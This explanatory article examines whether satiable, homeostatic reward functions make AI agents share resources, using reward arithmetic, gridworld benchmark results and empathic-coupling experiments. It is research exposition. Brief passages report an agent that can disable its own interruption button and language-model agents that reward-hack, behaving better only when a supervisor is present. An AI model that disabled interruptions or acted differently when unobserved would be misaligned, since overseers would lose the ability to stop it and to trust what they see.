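# Homeostatic objectives and resource sharing among multiple AI agents

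## Satiable needs and the claim that they leave more for others

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps temperature, blood sugar, water and other internal quantities within narrow limits. Some AI researchers propose building artificial agents that work the same way. An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Usually the objective is to make some quantity, such as points, profit or units produced, as large as possible. A homeostatic agent instead has needs, comparable to hunger or thirst, and each need has a level at which the agent has enough.

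Advocates of homeostatic objectives expect several safety benefits. One is that when agents share resources, those whose needs can be satisfied should leave more for the others and cooperate more readily. Everyday experience gives this idea mixed support, since people leave food on the table once they have eaten but fight over it when they are starving.

### Maximizers, set points and drives

A maximizer is an agent that always prefers more of the quantity it pursues. The standard example is an AI assigned to make paperclips, which keeps turning material into paperclips long after anyone has a use for them because its objective has no stopping point.

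A homeostatic objective is the goal of keeping a quantity near a target, called the set point, which may be a single value or a range. Both too little and too much of the quantity count as bad. The drive is a number that measures how far the agent's internal state is from the set point.

The vocabulary comes from the study of animal motivation, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave it a precise form. They started from a gap in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For a program, the designer decides what earns reward. For an animal there is no designer, so the theory needs some other account of where reward comes from. Keramati and Gutkin described the animal's state as a list of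 quantities h₁, h₂ and so on (glucose, body temperature, water), set beside a list of ideal values h₁*, h₂* and so on, and defined the drive as

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The drive is computed by raising the gap between each quantity's ideal and actual value to the power n, adding up the results and taking the m-th root. When n and m are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the actual and ideal values. The reward from an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

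The reward for an outcome therefore depends on the animal's current state. A meal earns a hungry animal a positive reward because it brings the animal closer to its set point. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that the same meal earns a negative reward when the animal is already at or past the set point. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals accordingly drink until they reach the set point and then stop. Real animals behave similarly. When experimenters gave thirsty animals water partly by mouth and partly through a stomach tube, the total amount determined when the animals stopped seeking more, whatever the route.

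In one sense a homeostatic agent maximizes too, since it learns to collect as much reward as it can. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the agent closest to its set point over time, provided the agent gives near events more weight than distant ones. (Without that weighting, an agent could swing far from its set point and back at no net loss, because the reward for returning would cancel the penalty for leaving.) A homeostatic agent differs from a maximizer, in the sense used here, because more of a resource such as food is better for it only up to a point.

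### A reward built from squared errors

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued for homeostatic goals in AI since 2017. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, suggest a simple reward for an agent with several needs (Three Laws is a co-author's screen name):

reward = −Σᵢ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The index i runs over the agent's needs. For each need, targetᵢ is the set point and actualᵢ is the current level. Squaring the gap between them penalizes a surplus of two as much as a shortage of two. It also penalizes large gaps disproportionately. A single gap of four becomes 16 when squared, while four gaps of one total only 4. The weight wᵢ sets how much a need matters relative to the others. Σ adds up the results for all the needs, and the minus sign turns the total into a penalty. The score therefore has no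 lower limit, and its maximum is zero, which the agent reaches when every need is at its target.

Squaring also prevents a surplus of one resource from making up for a shortage of another. Suppose an agent needs three units of food and three of water. A reward that added up units would give the same score to six units of food and no water as to three of each. Under squared error, with weights of one, the first combination scores −18 and the second scores zero.

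The formula is closely related to the drive that Keramati and Gutkin defined. For a single need, their drive equals the square of the gap when n is 4 and m is 2. With several needs the two formulas differ, because the root in the older one makes the needs interact. If an agent is three units short of food, the next unit of food lowers the drive by 5 when the agent lacks nothing else, but by only about 1.9 when it is also four units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because a strong need suppresses others in animals; hunger, for instance, inhibits sexual behaviour. In the squared-error reward, the value of food does not depend on thirst, and the agent works on whichever need reduces its penalty most for the effort.

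### Having enough, and wanting more a little less

It is easy to confuse satiation with diminishing marginal utility, the economists' principle that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. A small graph separates them. Put the amount an agent holds on the horizontal axis and its value to the agent on the vertical one. For a need of three units, the squared-error reward draws an inverted U: the curve climbs steeply from the left, levels off at three and comes down again on the far side. Diminishing marginal utility draws a curve that climbs and flattens but never turns down, and it may never become quite level either. The square root is a typical example. These are the numbers behind the two curves:

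| Units held | Squared-error reward, target 3 | Change from last unit | Square root | Change from last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | | 0 | |
| 1 | −4 | +5 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | 1.41 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 1.73 | +0.32 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 2.00 | +0.27 |
| 5 | −4 | −3 | 2.24 | +0.24 |

Up to three units, both agents value each new unit less than the last. The fourth unit harms the homeostatic agent but still adds 0.27 for the agent with the square-root curve. If the square-root agent gives up nothing by taking that unit, it takes it, and then the fifth and the sixth. It is still a maximizer, though a less eager one, and stops only when something else becomes a better use of its time. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* therefore treats homeostasis as a stronger constraint than diminishing returns.

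A need can also be satiable without being homeostatic. If the curve rises until three units and then stays flat, extra units neither help nor harm the agent, so it may or may not take them. It has a reason to leave them only if the curve falls after three.

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) applies the inverted U to the final goals of living things, which have natural limits. The flattening curve applies to instrumental goals, such as money, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else and which have no such limits. Agents can still conflict because many of the things they compete for are instrumental. An agent can have enough food today and still want more money, to be surer of food next year.

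Economists who study how to divide a fixed quantity call preferences with this one-humped shape "single-peaked". *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) defines them as preferences in which each agent has one best amount and, of two amounts on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. In that literature, agents report what they want and a rule fixes the shares. Much of the work goes into finding rules that are fair and under which no agent gains by lying, so fairness has to come from the rule rather than from the satiable preferences.

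### The argument for cooperation

Pihlakas expects more from the preferences themselves, starting with the case of a single agent. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* describes an AI with the task of making 100 paperclips. Once it has about 100 and its other needs are near their targets, it has almost nothing left to gain and can stay idle, whereas a maximizer would keep looking for improvements. If a need falls short of its target, the agent works on it. As the gap closes, further effort brings less reward, and the agent switches to whichever need is now worse off. Extreme measures to meet one need are rarely worthwhile, because overshooting its target and neglecting the other needs both reduce reward.

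Pihlakas then applies this reasoning to groups, arguing that an agent whose gain from capturing resources is limited has no incentive to hoard them endlessly and is less likely to become power-hungry. Several such agents can settle into states where each has what it needs, which makes sharing easier than when every agent keeps trying to raise its own score. Pihlakas also imagines agents that voluntarily yield when another agent's need becomes more urgent. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* is more cautious. It describes not being greedy as a "proto-cooperative" trait that may later support cooperation, and offers a suite of simulated environments for measuring it.

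Some of these steps are better supported than others. The shape of the curve directly implies that an agent has no motive to take more than enough. It does not imply that the agent will yield to another agent's more urgent need, because the formula adds up only the agent's own needs unless a designer includes the other agent's hunger. Pihlakas presents yielding as part of what success would look like, which seems right. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* lists the coordination of several agents among its open problems and suggests that some hierarchy of authority would probably have to keep homeostatic agents from interfering with one another's set points. Pihlakas also concedes other risks, including that agents without limits on their goals could come to dominate agents with them.

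### Three kinds of sharing

Part of the trouble is that "sharing" covers at least three kinds of conduct, and they ask different things of an agent.

An agent leaves a surplus by not taking resources it has no use for. It loses nothing by doing this, and it does not need to know that other agents exist.

Giving is harder when an agent must hand over something it still needs or work to get something to another agent. Even spare food can take work to deliver. An agent that is content to sit idle once fed will leave the food where it is, which does little for a neighbour who cannot reach it.

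Another case is restraint under scarcity, where each agent has to stop short of its own target for all of them to get something.

The squared-error reward gives agents a reason only to leave a surplus. A designer who wants agents to give even when it leaves them worse off has to add something else. One candidate is homeostatic coupling, which adds a partner's drive to the agent's own so that the partner's need counts as the agent's need. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tests this in simulated agents that can feed a trapped partner. Restraint might come from a similar addition, or from rules that the agents agree on or that someone enforces.

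Each body of evidence on satiable agents and sharing tests one or more of these kinds of conduct. Gifts of livestock between herders provide evidence about surplus and giving. Experiments in which language models draw on a common-pool resource, a stock that one agent's use reduces for the others, mostly test restraint. Good results on surplus would give little reason to expect restraint, as a small example shows.

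### Twelve units a day, then six

Three agents share a store that receives twelve units of food every morning. Each agent needs three units a day, and uneaten food spoils overnight. Each agent's reward is minus the square of its gap, with a weight of one. All three are self-interested, meaning that no agent's reward depends on how the others fare.

Each agent eats three units and reaches zero, the best possible score, which leaves three of the twelve units. A fourth unit would lower any agent's score to −1, so they all leave the rest alone, and a newcomer with the same appetite could live on it. Three maximizers with a reward of one point per unit would take all twelve, because each gains from every unit it can get. They would end up with four each if they were equally quick and a much less even split if they were not, but either way nothing would be left for the newcomer. Agents with the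 square-root curve would also empty the store.

When food is plentiful, then, satiable needs do leave more for others, even if the agents have no goodwill toward each other. But this depends on the food spoiling. Squared error penalizes an agent for eating too much, but not for storing food out of others' reach. If the food kept, an agent that planned for shortages might well take the three spare units.

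Suppose the delivery falls to six units. The three agents need nine in total, and an even split would give each of them two. But an agent with two units still gains a point by eating a third, so none of them stops at two. If two agents reach the store first, they eat three units each and the last agent gets nothing. The penalties are then 0, 0 and 9. An even split would have left each agent with a penalty of 1, for a total of 3 instead of 9. If each fed agent gave up one unit, its own penalty would rise by 1 and the hungry agent's would fall from 9 to 1. Neither fed agent has any reason to do this, because its reward doesn't include the hungry agent's penalty.

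The same arithmetic makes an agent compete harder the further it falls below its target, because under squared error each additional missing unit adds more to the loss than the one before. If the target is three units, the first missing unit adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. Suppose the designer also gives each agent a penalty of 4 for every unit it steals. An agent with two units would gain 1 by stealing another, and an agent with one unit would gain 3, so neither steals. An agent with nothing would gain 5, so it steals despite the penalty.

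*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, recommends giving AI systems what they want when that takes few resources. It compares them to people, who can be hungry and still be good. The essay argues that almost anyone would probably lie, cheat or steal if eating depended on it, so most stable human organizations try to let their members meet basic needs cooperatively. On this view, the good behaviour of satiable agents depends heavily on someone keeping them supplied.

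*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* discusses a related problem within a single agent. An objective that the agent cannot reach may become a "negative utility monster", taking up all the agent's attention because it is always furthest from its target. The paper proposes triage, in which the agent has to give up some objectives. With six units and three agents, the triage would have to be between agents, and the formula doesn't determine which of them should go without.

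Satiation still helps somewhat in the lean case. No homeostatic agent eats more than three units, so at least two of the three agents get something, whereas one quick maximizer could take all six units. If fighting over food harms the agents, the steep penalty for a large deficit may also lead to a more equal division. An agent with nothing would accept harm of up to 5 to get its first unit, while a fed agent would accept no more than 1 to keep its third, so the fed agent might do better to give up that unit. But it would do so to avoid a fight, so an agent too weak to threaten one would still go hungry.

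## The gridworld benchmarks that score sharing

These calculations assume that agents always find the best action for their reward. Trained agents often fall well short of that, so the claim about satiable needs should also be tested with agents that have to find food, eat it and deal with a neighbour. Pihlakas built the suite of simulated environments in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* partly for this purpose.

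Joel Pyykkö, another independent researcher, co-wrote the first version of the paper in September 2024. That version compared two agents, one that acts at random and one that follows handwritten rules. The fifth version, which Pihlakas posted in November 2025, also included agents that learn by trial and error and one language model.

### From eating to sharing

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the published runs, the board is seven squares by seven, with walls filling the outer ring, which leaves 25 squares to move in. Each test lasts 400 steps. The software keeps separate scores for food eaten, hunger, overeating, injury and so on, so researchers can see whether an agent did well on one at the expense of another.

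There are nine environments in three stages. The first stage covers single needs and dangers:

- **Food Unbounded** rewards every bite without limit, to check that the agent can find food at all. (Pihlakas counts it as a warm-up and the other eight as the main benchmarks.)
- **Danger Tiles** adds squares that injure the agent.
- **Predators** adds animals that wander at random and injure any agent they step on.
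- **Food Homeostasis** penalizes the agent for being too hungry or too full.
- **Food Sustainability** has food that grows back, but more slowly when little is left.

The second stage gives the agent several goals at once:

- **Food-Drink Homeostasis** adds thirst, which eating cannot relieve.
- **Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold** adds coins that the agent can collect without limit, which may tempt it to neglect food and water.
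- **Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver** adds a second kind of coin, and the agent has to collect some of each instead of piling up one.

The third stage is **Food Sharing**, the only one of the nine designed around a second agent. The stages follow this order because an agent that can stop eating when full and leave gold alone when thirsty has already learned not to be greedy.

### Food that grows back

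Food Sustainability has one agent, which scores points only for eating. Food tiles appear at random places on the board. The fewer tiles there are, the more slowly new ones appear, and once the last tile is gone, none ever appear again. New tiles also stop appearing while the agent is eating, so an agent that eats without pause prevents the food from being replaced.

A text-only version of the problem by Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, makes the cost of greed easy to calculate. Each turn the agent decides how much of a stock to harvest, and the stock then regrows according to

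next stock = min(20, (units left + 1)^1.1)

If the agent leaves nothing, one unit grows back. If it leaves 5 units, the stock rises to about 7.2, and if it leaves 14, the stock rises to about 19.7. Suppose the stock starts at 20. An agent that takes everything gets 20 units on the first turn and one on every turn after that, or 119 in 100 turns. An agent that always leaves 14 units takes 6 at first and then about 5.7 per turn, which comes to about 570. (The gridworld is harsher, since there a stock of zero stays at zero.)

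The random agent scored highest in the gridworld, averaging 9.04 points per step. The best learning agent averaged 4.67, and no other agent reached 2. Pihlakas wrote a set of rules by hand to show roughly the best achievable score in each environment, but the agent following them averaged only 0.64. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find its first food by chance, and by then food has grown all over the board. The handwritten agent goes straight for the food, and its rules cover eating and food homeostasis but make little allowance for regrowth.

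This result should make one cautious about any measure that counts what an agent leaves behind, because neither the random agent nor GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, was holding back for anyone's sake. The random agent left food to grow because it was bad at finding it, but in a shared environment it would look considerate. GPT-4o-mini also left plenty in the text-only version, where it tended to let the stock fill up and then harvest less than it could have.

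The environment also does little to model satiable needs. Every bite earns points and there is no penalty for overeating, whereas an agent with a set point would have some reason to stop and let the food recover. There is only one agent, so any restraint it learns benefits only itself, later in the same episode.

### Two agents and one food tile

In Food Sharing, two agents have one food tile between them. The tile never runs out, but only one agent can eat from it at each step, so the agents compete for time at the tile.

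An agent has four scores. It gains food points when it eats and cooperation points when the other agent eats, and it loses points when it is short of food and when it moves. When one agent reaches the tile and starts eating, it collects food points while the other gets hungrier and collects cooperation points. If the first agent steps off, it loses points for moving, the other takes its place and the two swap roles. The pair does best by taking turns often enough to avoid hunger, but not so often that they lose many points by moving.

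The learning agents use three standard algorithms. DQN learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest prediction. PPO and A2C adjust the agent's behaviour more directly, making actions that turned out well more likely. Pihlakas ran each algorithm with three neural network designs (two CNNs, which suit images, and a simpler MLP). For every environment, Pihlakas trained each combination from scratch 100 times, for a million steps each time, and then tested it for 400 steps on board layouts it had not trained on.

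GPT-4o-mini received a written list of the objects around it and replied with one word naming its next action. It had one practice episode in which it saw its rewards, followed by one test episode without them. During the test, it still had its record of the practice episode. Pihlakas ran this only once per environment because of the cost.

The table gives average points per step. A range covers the different networks, and the Food Sharing figures are averages over the two agents.

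| Agent | Food Unbounded | Food Sustainability | Food Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 9.04 | −87.45 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | 1.03 to 1.91 | −87.34 to −81.79 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | 1.11 to 4.67 | −90.08 to −88.87 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 1.66 | −89.35 to −88.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | 1.05 | 11.35 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 0.64 | 41.50 |

A2C did worse than random even in Food Unbounded, where an agent has nothing to do except eat. Because it can't reliably find food when alone, the last column is weak evidence that the learning agents are selfish and the language model fairly cooperative. A2C's score of about −89 in Food Sharing must come from hunger and movement, the only two penalties in that environment, most likely because both agents hardly ate.

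DQN fed itself almost perfectly in Food Unbounded but still scored between −87 and −82 with a partner. Some of the difficulty may come from learning beside an agent whose behaviour keeps changing, but much of it came from the changing layouts. When Pihlakas kept the layout fixed, DQN with the simpler network reached −5.50 and PPO with the same network reached −3.64. The partner, the tile and the rewards were the same as before, so the agents had no more reason to share. DQN nevertheless improved by 76 points and PPO by 86, presumably because they could now learn where the food was.

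PPO scored −3.64 when the two agents had separate networks and −43.88 when they shared one. This is a little surprising, because a shared network learns from both agents' experience. Perhaps two agents that behave alike are more likely to head for the tile, or leave it, at the same time. With changing layouts, sharing a network had made almost no difference.

Even the best of these results is about 45 points below the handwritten rules' score. Poor turn-taking may explain the gap, but so could wasted movement or one agent staying on the tile while the other starves.

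### How the points add up

The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many points an agent gets by letting its partner eat. In Food Unbounded, an agent that eats at nearly every step averages just under 20 points per step, so a step of eating is worth about 20. If it is worth the same in Food Sharing, where only one agent can eat at a time, food brings the pair at most about 20 points per step, or 10 per agent.

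The agents with handwritten rules averaged 41.50. Hunger and movement can only lower a score, so at least 31.5 points per agent, or 63 for the pair, came from cooperation. Only one agent can earn cooperation points at any step, because the other is eating. Letting a partner eat must therefore be worth at least 63 points, more than three times as much as eating.

With those rewards, a maximizer has good reason to let its partner eat, because it gains more from its partner's meal than from its own until its hunger penalty outweighs the difference. It doesn't need to be satiable to do this. Two agents that take turns under this scoring have learned which behavior earns points, which is an achievement in a changing environment, but it isn't evidence that satiable needs make agents share.

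Food Sharing also leaves out the part of a homeostatic objective that should matter most here, the penalty for overeating, which would eventually push a full agent off the tile. It still penalizes hunger, so the agent has a need, but a fed agent keeps earning food points for every further bite. The benchmark therefore relies on cooperation points, instead of satiation, to get a fed agent to leave the tile.

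The points also reward leaving a surplus and showing restraint equally. An agent that leaves the tile when full earns the same points for its partner's next bite as one that leaves while still hungry. So does an agent that never had a chance to eat because its partner got there first and stayed. Pihlakas describes the points as a reward for letting the other agent eat, but an agent earns them when the other eats, even if it did nothing to allow it.

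Averaging over the pair adds to the problem, because the pair earns the same food and cooperation points whichever agent eats. Only the penalties for hunger and movement differ between a fair division and one in which a single agent does all the eating. GPT-4o-mini's score of 11.35 could come from turn-taking with some lapses, or from one well-fed agent and one hungry one. The software records each agent's scores separately, so a breakdown by agent and type of score would show which, without a new experiment.

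A single trial also can't show how much the language model's result would vary. The model beat every trained agent on changing layouts by more than 90 points, a gap that luck alone is unlikely to explain, but its exact score means little. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models. Pihlakas planned to run more language models, but the fifth version of the paper still includes only this one. The later work that Pihlakas lists, up to July 2026, includes text-only tests of balancing several goals and a study of obedience in language models, but no newer run of Food Sharing.

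### Comparison with two DeepMind suites

Pihlakas built the software on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an older suite from the AI company DeepMind (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The suite presents eight safety problems on boards no larger than ten squares by ten. In one, an agent walking to a goal has to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption stops it for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but the designers want an agent that doesn't press it.

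In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues used two scores. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures how well it did what the designers wanted. The two differ on purpose in several of the environments, where the hidden score shows how an agent behaves when it isn't rewarded for being safe. Researchers still use this method. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in one of these environments, where the agent loses points for stepping on a certain square only when a supervisor is present. The agents averaged 25.80 on the visible reward and 12.30 on the hidden score.

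Leike and colleagues left out problems with several agents because these proved harder to specify as gridworlds. Pihlakas added support for multiple agents, multiple scores, and layouts that change between training and testing. The extended software can also hide a score from the agents, and a test of whether satiation causes sharing would need to hide the cooperation score. However, Pihlakas's paper defines reward and score as the same function, so the agents in Food Sharing train on the behaviour the benchmark is supposed to detect.

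DeepMind's other relevant suite, Melting Pot, tests groups of agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios, some of which involve managing shared natural resources. Researchers train a population of agents in an environment, then test it there alongside agents it has not encountered before. The main score is the average reward of the agents being tested. Pihlakas contrasts this with scores that measure each agent's cooperation separately, and prefers very small environments because they leave fewer other explanations for a failure.

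Individual scores measure sharing better than a group average does. A group average can be high even when one member has taken nearly everything. It can also be high when the group has stripped the environment before outsiders got anything, because Melting Pot's main score excludes outsiders. In practice, Food Sharing differs less from Melting Pot than this suggests, since Pihlakas also publishes an average over both agents.

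Agapiou and colleagues also suggest secondary measures, including the average reward of the unfamiliar agents and how unequal their rewards are. The average reward comes close to measuring how much the tested agents leave for others. Unfamiliar partners are also useful because two agents that trained together may have settled into a routine that works only between them, such as one always waiting in a particular corner until the other has finished. Food Sharing cannot distinguish such a routine from a general readiness to take turns.

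### A controlled test

To test whether satiation causes sharing, a researcher could train groups of agents with the same algorithm, network, amount of training and environment, varying only how the agents value food. No agent would earn anything for cooperating. Five kinds of agent would cover the main possibilities. In this example, each agent needs three units of food a day, and its food points depend on the total it eats that day.

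| Agent | Reward for food | Effect of a fourth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | One point per unit | Gains as much as before |
| Maximizer with diminishing returns | Square root of units eaten | Gains a little |
| Satiable, without a penalty for excess | One point per unit up to three | No gain or loss |
| Homeostatic | Minus the squared distance from three | Loses a point |
| Maximizer with a small stomach | One point per unit | Would gain, but cannot eat it |

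A homeostatic agent eats less than an ordinary maximizer, which leaves more food for others whatever its motives. The maximizer that physically can't eat more than three units controls for this. If it leaves just as much food as the homeostatic agent, the benefit comes only from eating less. The two agents should behave differently if they can also carry food away and store it for points later, because the maximizer would then have a reason to hoard, while the homeostatic agent would have one only if it expected a shortage.

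A suitable environment for the maximizers already exists. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) introduced a game in which self-interested agents learn by trial and error to harvest a common-pool resource. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, in which agents earn one point for every apple, however many they have already eaten. Apples grow in separate patches on a 24-by-26-square map. They regrow sooner where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch gives up a guaranteed point for a later benefit that depends on every other agent leaving it too.

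The researcher could keep these rules and change only the value of an apple. HarvestPatch also lets agents punish each other, which takes one point from the punisher and 50 from the target. It would be best to switch this off at first, because agents might take fewer apples to avoid punishment, regardless of their appetite.

The amount of food should range from more than the agents need to less than they need. When there is plenty of food, the researcher could add a newcomer from outside the group and measure how much it eats, as in Melting Pot's secondary measure. When there is too little, the researcher should count how often an agent stops eating below its own target while another is hungrier. Giving food needs a separate measure, such as how often an agent spends effort to bring food to one that cannot reach it. A single cooperation score would mix these measures together.

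Every agent would also have to pass a test alone before joining a group, because an incompetent agent leaves food behind too, as the random agent's success in Food Sustainability shows. The homeostatic agents may well be the ones to fail. None of the learning agents in Pihlakas's gridworld did clearly better than random at keeping one need near its target, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that two small language models largely managed it in a text-only version. Until a homeostatic agent can reliably stop at three units, its behaviour in a group provides no evidence about satiable needs.

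Tests of language models need an extra precaution, because a prompt that mentions fairness or cooperation may produce sharing by itself. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) handles a similar problem in five of the DeepMind gridworlds by telling the model the layout and how its actions work, but nothing about safety or the hidden reward. A sharing test could likewise tell each agent about its own food and rewards, and describe the other agents only as part of the environment.

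If food were scarce and homeostatic agents still left more for a hungry neighbour than maximizers with small stomachs did, that would suggest that satiable needs encourage cooperation in a way the reward curve alone does not predict. A surplus left when food was plentiful would be less informative, because the reward curve already implies it.

The comparison would need many training runs for each kind of agent. In preliminary experiments with DQN, Pihlakas saw cases where the agent did notably well 95% of the time and failed badly the other 5%. A group that usually shares but sometimes strips every patch could still have a good average score, so the researcher should also report how often each kind of group destroys its food supply.

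## Homeostatic agents that choose whether to feed a partner

Food Sharing gives agents points whenever a partner eats, so it cannot show whether satiable needs lead to sharing. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) comes closer to a clean test of this. Its agents earn reward only for reducing a drive, and the experiments vary whose hunger counts towards that drive. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the full paper from 2025, added agents that must infer a partner's hunger from its outward appearance.

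### The Possessor and the Partner

The set-up comes from an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who put two brown capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh and gave food to only one, which shared it. In the simulation, an agent called the Possessor has an unlimited supply of food, and the other agent, the Partner, can only wait.

Each agent is either fed or hungry. At every step the Possessor either eats, which makes it fed, or passes food, which makes the Partner fed. A fed agent that gets no food at a step has a 10% chance of turning hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. The run ends if either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row.

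The Possessor's drive is −ln P\*, where P\* is the desirability of a state, set to 0.95 for fed and 0.05 for hungry. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when the Possessor is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward at each step is proportional to the fall in the drive.

If the Possessor's reward depends only on its own drive, it should always eat. Eating keeps it fed for certain, while passing leaves it with the 10% risk. The Partner's starvation would end the run for both agents, but this gives the Possessor no reason to help, because a fed agent has almost no drive left to reduce and so loses no reward when the run stops.

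Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. They distinguish cognitive empathy, which here means that an agent observes another agent's internal state, from affective empathy, which means that the other agent's state affects its own.

| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's state | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

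In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor's drive becomes

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

This is homeostatic coupling. The Possessor now loses reward when the Partner turns hungry and gains reward when the Partner eats.

The researchers trained the Possessor 20 times in each condition with PPO, one of the algorithms in Pihlakas's benchmark. Without coupling, it rarely passed food and the runs stayed short, even when it could see the Partner was hungry. With coupling, it kept both agents fed through long runs. In the affective condition, it passed food very often, apparently because it could not tell when the Partner needed any. In the full condition, it was more likely to pass food when the Partner was hungry.

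### How much the Partner's hunger has to count

These experiments use only one coupling weight, 0.5. The researchers do not calculate how small the weight could be, but their numbers allow a rough estimate.

The two drive levels, −ln 0.95 and −ln 0.05, differ by 2.94. When the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry, passing food gives the Possessor a 10% chance of a 2.94 rise in its own drive, an expected rise of 0.29. Passing also lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94 for certain, and the Possessor multiplies this drop by the coupling weight, w. Looking one step ahead, passing is the better choice if 2.94w is more than 0.29, so w has to exceed 0.1.

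If both are hungry, the Possessor gives up a certain gain of 2.94 to provide the same gain for the Partner. It would do that only with a weight above 1, which means caring more about the Partner's hunger than about its own. The same reasoning covers the other two cases:

| Possessor | Partner | Cost to the Possessor of passing | Benefit to the Partner | Passing pays if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
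| Fed | Hungry | 0.29 | 2.94 | 0.1 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Fed | Fed | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Hungry | Fed | 2.94 | 0.29 | 10 |

With a weight of 0.5, the Possessor should therefore feed itself first and then feed the Partner if the Partner is hungry. If it cannot see the Partner, passing food is worthwhile once the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds about 11%. The chance reaches that level after the Partner has gone two steps without food, so a fed Possessor should pass food about every third step. This fits the frequent passing in the affective condition.

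In the first case, a Possessor that looks further ahead needs even less coupling, roughly 0.01. This is because one meal keeps the Partner fed for ten steps on average, while a Possessor that becomes hungry can eat at the next step.

Satiation reduces what a homeostatic agent loses by giving food away. A maximizer that earns one point per meal loses a full point whenever it gives a meal away, however much it has already eaten. If the Partner's meals are also worth one point each, the maximizer will share only if it puts a weight above 1 on them. A fed homeostatic agent needs only a tenth of that weight, but with a weight of zero it has no motive to give, however little it would lose.

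Coupling could also produce restraint under scarcity. Take the earlier example of six units among three agents that need three each, where the first two eat everything. If one of those two could give up a unit, its own squared-error penalty would rise by 1 while the hungry agent's fell from 9 to 4. This pays at any weight above 0.2. A unit from the other fed agent would then cut the penalty from 4 to 1, which pays above one third. With a weight of 0.5 both agents give, and everyone ends up with two units. (Between 0.2 and one third only a single gift pays, and each fed agent would rather the other made it.)

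This depends on the steeper penalty for large shortages. In the capuchin task, an agent is either hungry or not, so a hungry Possessor with a weight of 0.5 feeds itself first.

### Delivering food and rescuing a partner

In the second experiment, the Possessor has to carry the food. The Partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five squares, and the food is at the right end. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of zero, and the drive is the square of the difference between energy and the set point. Each agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step and gets 0.1 from a meal. The run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

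Here, the Possessor gives up very little by feeding the Partner. Each agent needs a meal about every 33 steps. The Possessor can pick up and eat its own meal in two steps, and deliver one to the Partner and return in ten, so it could keep both of them alive by working 12 of every 33 steps. Food never runs out, and the Possessor would only increase its drive by eating more than it needs.

The uncoupled Possessors had enough to eat, spare food, and plenty of time to deliver it, but they did not learn to feed the Partner, whether or not they could see its energy. Being full gave them no reason to. Coupled Possessors did feed the Partner. In the affective condition, they fed it at many different energy levels, so its drive varied more than in the full condition.

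In the third experiment, both agents move freely in a two-dimensional field, and either can fetch food, eat it or hand it over. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on the other for food. While both can move, each also has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that immobilizes it. The victim loses 0.001 units of energy per step, so a rescuer has about 300 steps before the victim's energy reaches −1 and the run ends. Again, only coupled agents learned to help.

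In the field, the agents were too short-sighted for self-interest to make them rescue each other, even though either might need rescuing later. Training discounts rewards by 1% per step, so a future rescue counts for only about 5% of its value, averaged over the possible times of an agent's next accident. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that plan over thousands of steps, or about partners that remember who helped them.

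### Reading hunger from expressions

In all these experiments, any agent that can see the Partner's state or is coupled to it gets the exact state from the simulation. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* removes this direct access. The same fixed neural network turns each agent's energy into five visible numbers, which stand in for a facial expression. The Possessor trains a second network, the decoder, to recover its own energy from its own expression, then uses the decoder to estimate the Partner's energy from the Partner's expression.

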